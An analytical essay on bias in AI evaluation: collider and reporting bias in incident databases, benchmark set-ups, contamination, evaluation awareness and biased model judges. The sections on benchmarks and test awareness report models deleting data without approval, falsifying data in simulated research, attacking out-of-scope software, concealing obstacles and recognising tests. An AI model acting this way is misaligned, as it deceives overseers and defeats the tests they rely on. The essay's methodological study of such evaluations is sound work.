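Collider bias could also have distorted the old measure. An error is more likely if the agent is weak or the task is hard. Strong agents probably make errors mainly on hard tasks, so in a sample of errors they face harder tasks than weak agents do and may appear slower to recover. This could happen even if Arena had assigned the tasks at random.

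Epidemiologists found the same problem in hospital studies. The Catalogue of Bias entry *Admission rate bias* describes the distortion that arises when everyone in a study has been admitted to hospital, also called Berkson's bias after a 1946 paper on gallbladder disease and diabetes. Sackett later tested for it with interviews about respiratory diseases and diseases that affect movement. The odds ratio between the two was 4.06 among 257 people who had recently been in hospital, but 1.06, almost no association, among 2,783 people from the general population. According to the entry, both kinds of disease made people more likely to enter hospital, so admission was a collider.

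An incident database can create a false association in the same way. Suppose companies run 10,000 deployments of AI systems. Some leak personal data and some invent facts. Each fault affects 10% of deployments, independently of the other. People report 1% of deployments with neither fault (for some other problem), 30% of those with only one and 50% of those with both.

| | Deployments | Share reported | Reports |
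|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fault | 8,100 | 1% | 81 |
| Leaks data only | 900 | 30% | 270 |
| Invents facts only | 900 | 30% | 270 |
| Both faults | 100 | 50% | 50 |

Across all deployments, the odds ratio between the faults is (100 × 8,100) ÷ (900 × 900), or 1. In the reports, it is (50 × 81) ÷ (270 × 270), or about 0.06. Among the reported systems, 16% of those that leak data also invent facts, compared with 77% of those that don't leak. An analyst who saw only the reports might conclude that preventing leaks makes systems invent facts.

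Selective reporting multiplies the true odds ratio by (0.50 × 0.01) ÷ (0.30 × 0.30), a factor that depends only on the reporting rates. If people reported only 3% of deployments with a single fault, the odds ratio in the reports would be about 5.6, and the faults would seem to occur together. The error can therefore run in either direction, as it can in medicine. The Catalogue's entry cites research on whether malaria raises the risk of salmonella infection among children in hospital. Children with salmonella appeared less likely to have malaria than uninfected children (odds ratio 0.4), but more likely to have it than children with other bacterial infections (1.9).

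### How incidents get into a database

The AI Incident Database is one of the largest collections of reported AI failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports it contained in March 2025. People submit published reports, mostly news articles, through a web form, and editors review them. Most contributors have submitted only one report, but a handful have submitted hundreds, and the most active are current or former editors. The founders modelled the database on those used in aviation safety, but aviation databases draw on specialist investigations, which most AI incidents never get.

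Media attention therefore strongly influences what the database contains. This is ascertainment bias, because some harms are much more likely than others to become news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, using three public collections that rely mainly on English-language sources. According to the paper, these collections favour sudden, alarming events with legal consequences. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot, for example, may never produce an event that a newspaper would report.

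Large American companies also get more coverage. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the United States accounted for 46.9% of incidents in another collection, AIAAIC, compared with 5.9% for China. The AI Incident Database lists Tesla as the deployer in 39 incidents and Cruise, a robotaxi company, in 12. These counts can't show whose cars were safer, since Tesla had far more on the road. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

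The media's choice of which incidents to cover could also affect comparisons within a database. Richards and colleagues found that many incidents involving big technology companies drew few or no formal responses, while deepfakes by unknown people led to the greatest demands for new laws. This may be because a famous company's minor error can make the news, whereas an unknown person's deepfake has to be shocking to be covered. Coverage would then be a collider, and the pattern might not hold among all incidents. Richards and colleagues say that their patterns may not be representative.

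### Counting harms without counting uses

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the researchers explain that the number of reported incidents combines three quantities. In simplified form:

reported incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

If reports double, people may be using AI twice as much, each use may have become twice as dangerous, or journalists may be covering twice as large a share of the harms. The database can't distinguish these explanations because it contains only the reports. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating use separately, for example from surveys, and comparing trends instead of totals. If use tripled while reports doubled, harm per use fell by a third, provided the share of harms reported stayed the same.

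That share probably does change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, identifies two opposing pressures on it. Growing public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, which can make harm appear to rise with use. As AI becomes routine, an individual failure may attract less coverage, which has the opposite effect. Nobody can tell from the number of reports which of these pressures is stronger.

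Mengesha and colleagues' own example shows how unstable incident counts can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, with two cases of harm, and 12 entries for 2025, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Six of the 2025 entries describe individual people and three describe safety tests, so most of the total probably comes from the other three, which each cover many people. One of those three is based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Much of the apparent increase may reflect what companies and professional bodies disclosed rather than a change in how chatbots behaved.

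Analysts can sometimes calculate how much unreported incidents might change a result. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends giving a range that widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. Suppose systems A and B are used equally, but A has twice as many reported harms. If people report between 10% and 50% of the harms from each system, and the share can differ between the two, the true number for A could be from 0.4 to 10 times the number for B, so the reports don't show which system is more harmful.

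The same paper says that the most direct solution is to get audit data from the organisations that use the systems, including records of failures caught in time. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents by May 2026, and none of those laws requires the reports to be published.

An incident database can still show that a type of harm occurs, because one well-documented case is enough. Mengesha and colleagues treat the recorded total as a firm minimum. This is reasonable for confirmed cases, but the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, and some allegations may be wrong. The database can't show how often a harm occurs per use, or whether one system is safer than another.

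### Verdicts on the entries

Confounding by indication does not carry over to Arena's anonymous battles, because neither the user nor the prompt determines which models answer.

Reporting bias takes the same form on leaderboards as in medical research. Developers can choose which scores to publish, just as drug companies can choose which trials to publish. The medical remedy of disclosing every result would work for leaderboards too. Where a leaderboard ranks models by votes, another remedy is to collect new votes on the released model.

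Volunteer bias also applies unchanged to Arena's voters, who choose to take part in an evaluation just as people volunteer for a medical study.

Ascertainment bias applies unchanged to incident databases, where media attention makes some harms more likely to appear than others.

Admission rate bias applies here with publicity in place of hospital admission, and the error can go in either direction. The Catalogue recommends choosing controls from the general population, but there is no public list of AI deployments to choose from, so researchers need records from the companies that run the systems. The broader entry on collider bias applies without changes because it isn't limited to hospital patients.

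## Fixed benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Evaluators give every task to every model, which rules out confounding by indication if the conditions are the same. Benchmarks can mislead when conditions differ, when the tasks are unlike the work people want done, when a model has been exposed to the tasks before, or when it detects that it is being tested.

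### Different tools, prompts and budgets

Developers often publish scores for their own models, and each decides which tools the model can use, how to word its instructions and how much computing to allow. Write Y(m, s) for the success rate of model m under set-up s. If one developer tests model A under set-up 1 and another tests model B under set-up 2, the gap between their scores is:

Y(A, 1) − Y(B, 2) = (Y(A, 1) − Y(B, 1)) + (Y(B, 1) − Y(B, 2))

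Only the first bracket compares the models, since the second is the effect of the set-up on model B. Suppose A solves 60% of tasks without a web browser and 70% with one, while B solves 62% and 72%. If only A's developer allows the browser, the published scores are 70% and 62%. A appears to be 8 points better, although B is 2 points better under either set-up.

This is confounding, because the developer determines both the model and the set-up, and the set-up affects the score. It differs from confounding by indication because nobody picked the model to suit the task. The closest entry in the Catalogue of Bias is performance bias, which covers systematic differences between study groups in the care they receive, apart from the treatment under study.

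OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 provides a possible example of confounding by indication in a benchmark. OpenAI reported a score of 78.3% for Astra on a test called Agents' Last Exam, against 72.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). According to a footnote, the comparison left out nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 had used a fallback model. If something about those tasks triggered the switch, the task affected which model answered, and including those tasks would have confounded the comparison. Leaving them out removes that problem, but the models are then compared on a different set of tasks from the full test.

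If both scores leave out the nine tasks, the worst case for Astra is that Fable 5.2 and its fallback would have solved all nine and Astra none. Astra's 5.5-point lead would then shrink but not disappear if the test had at least 164 other tasks, since 5.5% of 164 is just over nine. On a shorter test the order could reverse, although such a lopsided result is unlikely.

Scores also depend on how much computing effort a model uses. Astra scored 78.3% with its "extra high" reasoning setting and 77.6% with the maximum. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4% at about the same cost per task, so Astra led by 0.9 points at the first setting and 0.2 at the second. A developer who publishes the better of two settings gains a small advantage, as does one who publishes the best of several leaderboard scores.

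Even when one organisation runs all the tests, budgets can differ. On an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, but GeekPark reports that they cost an average of $26.54 and $4 per task, respectively. We can use these scores to tell which model does better at those settings, but not which would do better on the same budget, which is a different estimand.

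A developer with access to both models can avoid most of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and risks, describes a replay of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next turn. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI chose this design because real usage would have confounded the comparison. Each model kept its own system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), so the result applies to the models as OpenAI deploys them, not to the models alone.

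### The mix of tasks

Giving every model the same tasks makes a comparison fair only for those tasks. The Catalogue of Bias' *Spectrum bias* entry describes a similar problem in medicine, which arises when researchers study a diagnostic test in a different range of people from those it is meant for.

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. (The entry's definitions are wrong, as a reader pointed out in a comment. They describe the share of positive and negative results that are correct.) Severe disease is easier to detect than mild disease, so a study of severe cases overstates sensitivity. Completely healthy people produce fewer false positives than patients who have similar complaints but not the disease, so a study with healthy controls overstates specificity.

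The entry cites a review in which studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls overestimated accuracy the most. They overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio by a factor of 4.9, but this figure is very uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37 and is therefore consistent with no overestimate. Studies that did not recruit patients consecutively overestimated the same ratio by 50%.

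In a benchmark, the model takes the place of the diagnostic test and the tasks take the place of the patients. If pₘₖ is the success rate of model m on tasks of type k, and wₖ is the share of tasks of that type, the score is:

Score(m) = Σₖ wₖ × pₘₖ

The weights add up to 1. The benchmark's developer chooses them, often without meaning to, by deciding how many tasks of each type to write. The choice can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

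| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks | 90% | 70% |
| Success on office tasks | 50% | 65% |
| Score if 60% of tasks are software | 74% | 68% |
| Score if 20% of tasks are software | 58% | 66% |

If w is the share of software tasks, A leads by 20w − 15(1 − w) points. A is ahead when w is above 15 ÷ 35, or about 43%, and behind when w is below that. No choice of weights can reverse the order if one model is better at every type of task, so publishing the success rates for each type lets readers check whether the weights could change the order.

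They seem to matter for current models. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 62 to 59 on Artificial Analysis's general index but lost 53 to 58 on its index for coding agents. In a weighted average of the two indices, Opus 5.5 would lead if coding had more than 37.5% of the weight.

Developers also build tests from the failures of earlier models. OpenAI made its safety benchmark from conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Its fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, came from AI attackers instructed to defeat past GPT models. OpenAI says it therefore expects older models to score lower.

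This kind of selection can make a new model look better than the old one when it isn't. Suppose both models fail on 10% of all requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only from the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 90%. Real models share many weaknesses, which would make the gap smaller, but the error always favours the new model. OpenAI took half the jailbreaks from an attacker that had not supplied training data. That helps to show whether the model can resist attacks unlike those it trained on, but it doesn't correct for choosing attacks that worked on older models.

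### What METR's time horizon leaves out

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model should complete half the time, also depends on which tasks are in the test. In a January 2026 note, one of the measure's creators at METR wrote that staff there, like most benchmark developers, mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one to two years. The note acknowledges that this could cause selection bias but does not estimate how much.

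Suppose today's best model can do 30 of 100 day-long tasks, and next year's will do 50. A benchmark developer leaves out the 30 that are already solved and 40 that look too hard. Next year's model solves 20 of the remaining 30, so the benchmark score rises from 0% to 67%, while success on all 100 tasks rises only from 30% to 50%. The benchmark understates what today's model can do and exaggerates the progress. The effect on METR's results should be weaker, because its tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000 and include many that models solve easily.

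Other choices probably make models look more capable than they would be at real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly well defined, and they require little knowledge of a particular company or code base. They must also be easy to grade automatically. Developers train models on tasks like these, so METR considers it hard to design gradable tasks that do not overestimate real-world performance.

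The type of work makes a much larger difference. METR's original tasks were mainly about software and research. When it applied the same method elsewhere, time horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about two minutes for making coffee and about two hours for METR's standard tasks. A single number for "the length of task AI can do" therefore means little unless the type of task is specified. In some data, length may not be a good guide to difficulty. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance software job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success.

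The human timings are uncertain too. METR discards failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken that person more than six hours. Epidemiologists similarly count a patient who leaves a study alive as having survived at least until then. METR says that counting failed attempts this way would increase its task lengths. It also averages successful attempts with the geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean would give times about 25% longer.

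METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks were drawn, but not for a systematic preference for one kind of task. METR's author is more confident in the long-run trend, a doubling of the time horizon every six to seven months. That seems right for software and research tasks, since an error that affects every model equally would change the trend's level but not its slope. But selecting tasks according to what current models can do may not affect every model equally.

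### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. The model may then reproduce a memorized answer to a problem it could not have solved, and the score will overstate how well it would do on new tasks.

Benchmark contamination raises the score of a model that has already seen the test items. It is an information bias, because the exposure affects the recorded result without an equal change in ability. The closest match in health research is the PROBAST+AI question about whether developers kept test data separate from the data used to build the model. Sackett's list uses "contamination bias" for a different error, in which members of a control group accidentally get the treatment. This makes the groups more alike and usually hides part of the treatment's effect.

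Testing models on new items is the obvious remedy for contamination. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models had learned about these flaws in training, so it built another version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra again did substantially better than Sol, so memory probably doesn't explain its whole lead. But the result doesn't show how much contamination added to the original scores, because the new flaws may be easier or harder to exploit.

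An estimate of contamination needs a control for difficulty. One option is to give the old and new items to people, or to a model trained before the old items appeared, and subtract their difference from that of the model under test:

contamination effect = (old − new, tested model) − (old − new, control)

Suppose a model scores 80% on old items and 68% on new ones, while people who have seen neither set score 70% and 65%. The new items seem about 5 points harder, so contamination would explain the other 7 points of the model's 12-point drop. This calculation assumes that the extra difficulty affects people and the model equally. Creating the new items by changing the names and numbers in the old ones makes that assumption more plausible, but training on the originals may still raise the model's score on the new versions.

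### Models that recognise a test

Even a test made entirely of new items can mislead if the model behaves differently during a test. The Catalogue of Bias entry on the *Hawthorne effect* shows how strongly people can react to being watched. In one example, medical staff followed hand-washing rules 55% more when they knew about the observers. In another, staff cleaned their hands five times per patient per hour with an observer present and twice without one. The effect varies so much that reviewers of 19 studies could not calculate an overall figure.

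The *Apprehension bias* entry in the Catalogue of Bias covers largely unconscious reactions. Having their blood pressure taken can make people anxious, which raises it. In 37 of 41 studies, average readings were higher in a clinic than elsewhere.

AI researchers use the term evaluation awareness when a model appears to recognise that it is being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. Researchers usually look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning. The table gives the rates that OpenAI published in September 2026, including results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

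| Data | Model | Runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding sessions | Several | 0.76% |
| Replayed coding sessions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed coding sessions | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, extra high effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, extra high effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. According to GeekPark, the system card for GPT-6.2 reported suspicion of a test in 85% of test runs. The GeekPark article does not name the tests, so the figure may not be comparable with those in the table.

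A high rate of awareness does not by itself bias a result. The size of the bias also depends on how much awareness changes behaviour:

bias = (awareness rate in tests − awareness rate in use) × effect of awareness on behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test and 1% of the runs where it does. If it suspects a test in half of test runs and 1% of real runs, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.5%, but the rate in real use will be almost 4%. If suspecting a test doesn't change its behaviour, the two rates will be the same.

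The effect of test awareness on behaviour is hard to measure. Comparing aware with unaware runs isn't enough, because the tasks that look most like tests may also be the most tempting ones. Across all the replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer. Stated awareness therefore does not explain Astra's better result, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down. OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning was less revealing than its predecessor's.

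In a simulated research task run by Apollo, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised tests and Apollo had only three days for testing.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges, and in some runs it attacked external software projects that were not part of the task. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it correctly believed that nothing was real, the test would overstate the danger. This resembles what the Catalogue of Bias calls hypothetical bias, a difference between what people say they would do and what they do. But in earlier incidents, other developers'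 models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted, so a model's belief about whether its environment is real is not a reliable safeguard.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results also don't fit the idea that awareness simply improves behaviour. GeekPark reports that the model concealed obstacles, such as a missing file, in 22.28% of the relevant tests, up from 11.09% for GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed similarly on most other alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That conclusion would follow if awareness mainly hides bad behaviour, which is plausible, but these results don't establish it.

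As in medical studies, being tested changes what the test measures, and one remedy is to make the observation hard to notice. OpenAI checked its replay by asking another model to tell real sessions from replayed ones. That model mistook the replayed session for the real one 42.6% of the time, while perfect imitation would give 50%.

The comparison is less helpful in other respects. Patients usually know they are in a study because researchers have told them, whereas a model has to infer it from the task. Both groups in a trial normally know they are being observed, so comparing them cancels out much of the Hawthorne effect. The effect does not cancel out if two AI models differ in how often they recognise the same test, as Sol and Astra did. For this reason, OpenAI suggests treating results from models that reason about how they will be graded much like contaminated results. New items would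 fix contamination, but a model can still recognise a test it has never seen.

### Comparing old scores with new ones

People often judge progress by comparing a new model's score with an older model's score at launch. The Catalogue of Bias entry *Chronological bias* includes differences between early and late participants caused by changes in definitions or diagnostic skills. In its example, doctors in more recent years classified more prostate cancer samples as high-grade, so an analyst who compared grades from different years could mistake a change in grading for a change in the disease.

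Benchmarks change in the same way. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores in one system card with those in earlier ones, because its policies, graders and data change. It expanded its misbehaviour monitoring from 6 categories to 11. It also found more reasoning about grading and monitoring in replayed conversations than in an earlier measurement of GPT-5.6, and attributed the increase to a change in the conversations. Within three weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra, it corrected a faulty configuration in a health benchmark and updated some of its alignment tests.

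Evaluators can correct for this by running the old model again on the current version of the test. Suppose it scored 70% at launch and a new model scores 78% today. If the old model now scores 75%, the test has become 5 points easier and only 3 of the 8 points are progress. The rerun has to use the same version of the old model, and OpenAI notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of earlier models. If a developer has withdrawn the model, evaluators can apply the new grading rules to its stored answers, as pathologists can regrade old tissue samples. This corrects for changes in grading but not for changes in the tasks.

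### Verdicts on the entries

Confounding by indication does not affect a benchmark on which every model attempts every task, but it can occur if the system switches models during the test, as Fable 5.2 did.

Performance bias arises in benchmarks when models are given different tools, prompts or computing budgets, just as it arises in health studies when groups receive different medical care. Evaluators can prevent it by giving every model the same set-up, or by testing each model under every set-up.

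Spectrum bias also applies unchanged to benchmarks. The Catalogue advises researchers to recruit consecutive patients from the population that will use the test, and evaluators can similarly draw consecutive or random tasks from real work.

Sackett's contamination bias does not carry over to test items in training data, despite the shared name.

The Hawthorne effect applies in a modified form, because the model being tested can react to the content of a task even when no observer is present. Apprehension bias does not apply when only a model is tested. The Catalogue of Bias defines it as the response of people who are worried or concerned about being observed, and a model recognising a test is not evidence that it is worried.

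Chronological bias affects fixed benchmarks just as it does observational health studies. Evaluators who still have the old model can correct it more directly than doctors can, by repeating the test.

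## Scores given by human raters and model judges

A program can score a benchmark that has an answer key, but many tasks, such as giving medical advice or writing a report, have no single right answer. For these tasks, evaluators rely on human raters or on model judges, which are AI models that grade AI output. Both make mistakes, and how much the mistakes distort a comparison between models depends mainly on whether they affect each model equally.

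### Equal errors shrink a difference

A judge that marks each answer right or wrong works like a diagnostic test. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a model's true success rate is p, the judge will report:

observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term counts the right answers that the judge passes, and the second counts the wrong answers it passes. Epidemiologists call such errors misclassification. According to the Catalogue of Bias entry *Misclassification bias*, the errors are non-differential if they are equally likely in every group and differential otherwise.

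Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and that model A truly succeeds on 70% of tasks and model B on 50%. The judge will report success rates of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 69% for A and 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 55% for B, so a 20-point gap appears as 14 points. When the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the gap is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.7 here. A judge that guesses at random has a J of 0 and would find no difference between any two models.

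Equal errors therefore keep the models in the same order as long as J is above 0, but they may make a small real difference too small to detect. The Catalogue of Bias calls this insensitive measure bias.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low success rates and understates high ones. The switch comes at a true success rate of (1 − Sp) ÷ (2 − Se − Sp), which is about 67% for this judge, so it slightly understates A and overstates B.

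### Unequal errors can reverse a ranking

Now suppose the judge is more lenient towards model B and passes more of its wrong answers, while treating model A as before.

| Specificity for model B | Score for A | Score for B | A's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 69% | 55% | 14 points |
| 0.6 | 69% | 65% | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 69% | 70% | −1 point |

In the last row, the worse model ranks first. The Catalogue's entry gives a medical example of a similar reversal. Among healthy men who had never smoked, being overweight was associated with a lower risk of death (hazard ratio 0.85) when researchers measured height and weight, but with a higher risk (1.24) when the men reported their own.

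Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that model judges reversed the ranking of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on real results from the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points when scored against the key. Two model judges, which were given each model's reasoning but not its final answer, put Gemma behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points.

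Most of the problem was in sensitivity, the share of correct answers that a judge passed. One judge, Mistral Large, passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The other judge was itself a Gemma model and was almost as uneven, so favoring its own model family can't be the explanation. The wording of the task may be part of the explanation, because Fiedler asked the judges whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, and a model can pick the right option after reasoning badly.

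A scorer can be accurate overall and still err more often on some groups of responses than on others. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, then tried different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer that combined rules with a model judge flagged responses for unsupported claims. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect, was 0.916 across all prompts, but it wrongly flagged 2.6% of acceptable responses under one prompt and 33.3% under another.

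Crayton then checked 300 matched cases. According to the scorer, unsupported claims were 9.3 points more common after a prompt that expressed certainty than after a neutral one. A second AI model, working from a written rubric, put the difference at 2.3 points, which is consistent with no effect. The second model's ratings don't establish which claims were actually unsupported, and the 33.3% comes from only 21 responses. The 7-point disagreement on the matched cases is harder to dismiss as chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 12.8 points.

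### Why more graded answers do not help

Grading more answers reduces only random error. In the last row of the table, B's apparent 1-point lead would have a margin of error of about 4 points if the judge graded 1,000 answers from each model, so a careful analyst would call it a tie. With 100,000 answers from each model, the margin would be 0.4 points, and the analyst would confidently but wrongly report that B is better.

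Frauen and colleagues make the same point about a judge that is biased towards long answers. Without unbiased human labels, evaluators can't tell from the judge's scores alone how much a change to a model helps its users, however many answers the judge grades.

### Correcting the scores

If evaluators know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true success rate:

p = (observed rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

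Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. It gives (0.69 − 0.2) ÷ 0.7 = 70% for model A, and (0.70 − 0.5) ÷ 0.4 = 50% for model B in the last row of the table.

To find the error rates, evaluators need a sample of answers from each model with labels they trust, usually from experts. An analyst who applied A's specificity to B would get (0.70 − 0.2) ÷ 0.7 = 71%, which leaves B ahead. The Catalogue's entry similarly recommends error rates from the study's own population or a similar one, and warns that correction does not always reduce bias.

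In Fiedler's biology results, correcting both models' scores with error rates from Qwen's answers alone gave estimates much further from the truth than the raw scores. The corrected scores put Gemma 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with the other. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimate with Mistral Large as judge close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. The correction divides by J, which was only about 0.09 for Mistral Large on Gemma's answers, so small errors in the inputs became very large errors in the result.

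Too few labels cause the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether AI systems recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

**Prediction-powered inference** is a newer method that starts from the trusted labels and uses the judge only to make them go further. People label a random sample of the answers, and the judge grades all of them. In its current form, the estimate is:

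p = people's pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate overall − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Suppose people pass 72% of the sample, while the judge passes 71% of the sample and 69% of all answers. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 72 + (69 − 71) = 70%. The judge's bias affects both of its rates, so it cancels out. The remaining difference suggests that the sample was, by chance, slightly easier than the full set. Analysts choose λ to reduce random error, and it falls towards 0 if the judge's grades are a poor guide to the human grades. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to separate success rates for each kind of task, and never treats the judge's scores as substitute labels.

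The difference in precision can be large. Suppose a model's true success rate is 70%, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and people label 200 of 2,000 answers. Formulas from Lee and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues imply these approximate 95% margins of error:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Judge's grades with the Rogan-Gladen correction | 7 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 6 points |
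| Prediction-powered inference | 5 points |

The older Rogan-Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the judge, but it doesn't require the labelled sample to have the same share of right answers as the full set. When *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied that share, the correction's average bias stayed under 0.7 points, while the paper's own method was off by up to 14 points.

The judge's error rates still have to be the same in the set where they are measured and the set where they are applied. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model judge to decide whether different reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. The researchers measured its error rates on a sample built around AI reviews and also applied them to pairs of human reviews. They acknowledge that they did not test this step.

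### What judges favour

Some unequal errors come from the judge's preferences. The closest entry in the Catalogue of Bias is *Observer bias*, which covers systematic differences between the truth and what an observer records. The main remedy is blinding, which means keeping assessors from knowing which treatment each patient received. The entry cites reviews of trials that had both blinded and unblinded assessors. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect by 36% on average in trials with yes-or-no outcomes and by 68% in trials that used measurement scales.

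Blinding is much less effective with model judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions doctors had asked about patient care. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

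All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers revealed the names, the effect fell by 0.09 places. The judges were apparently responding to something in the answers themselves, such as style or the choice of evidence. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference.

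Favouritism of this size can change a ranking even in a panel of eight. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 with 4.39. Excluding each model's vote on its own answers would change the averages to about 4.67 and 4.47, putting Sonnet ahead.

Claude Opus 5 favoured its own answers by 0.97 places, which is below average. A simpler measure would have made this bias look extreme, because Opus ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers. But the whole panel also ranked Opus first in 69.3% of judgments.

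Model judges also favor answers from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four older families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, seeing every pair in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers. An answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from the others (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Text from their own family was more predictable to the judges, and adjusting for this removed 61% of the effect in the researchers' statistical model. Predictability may therefore explain much of the preference, although the adjustment can't prove it.

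Model judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if the answer was their own. In the earlier example, a 50% increase in mistaken passes would lower specificity from 0.8 to 0.7 and raise model B's score from 55% to 60%. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

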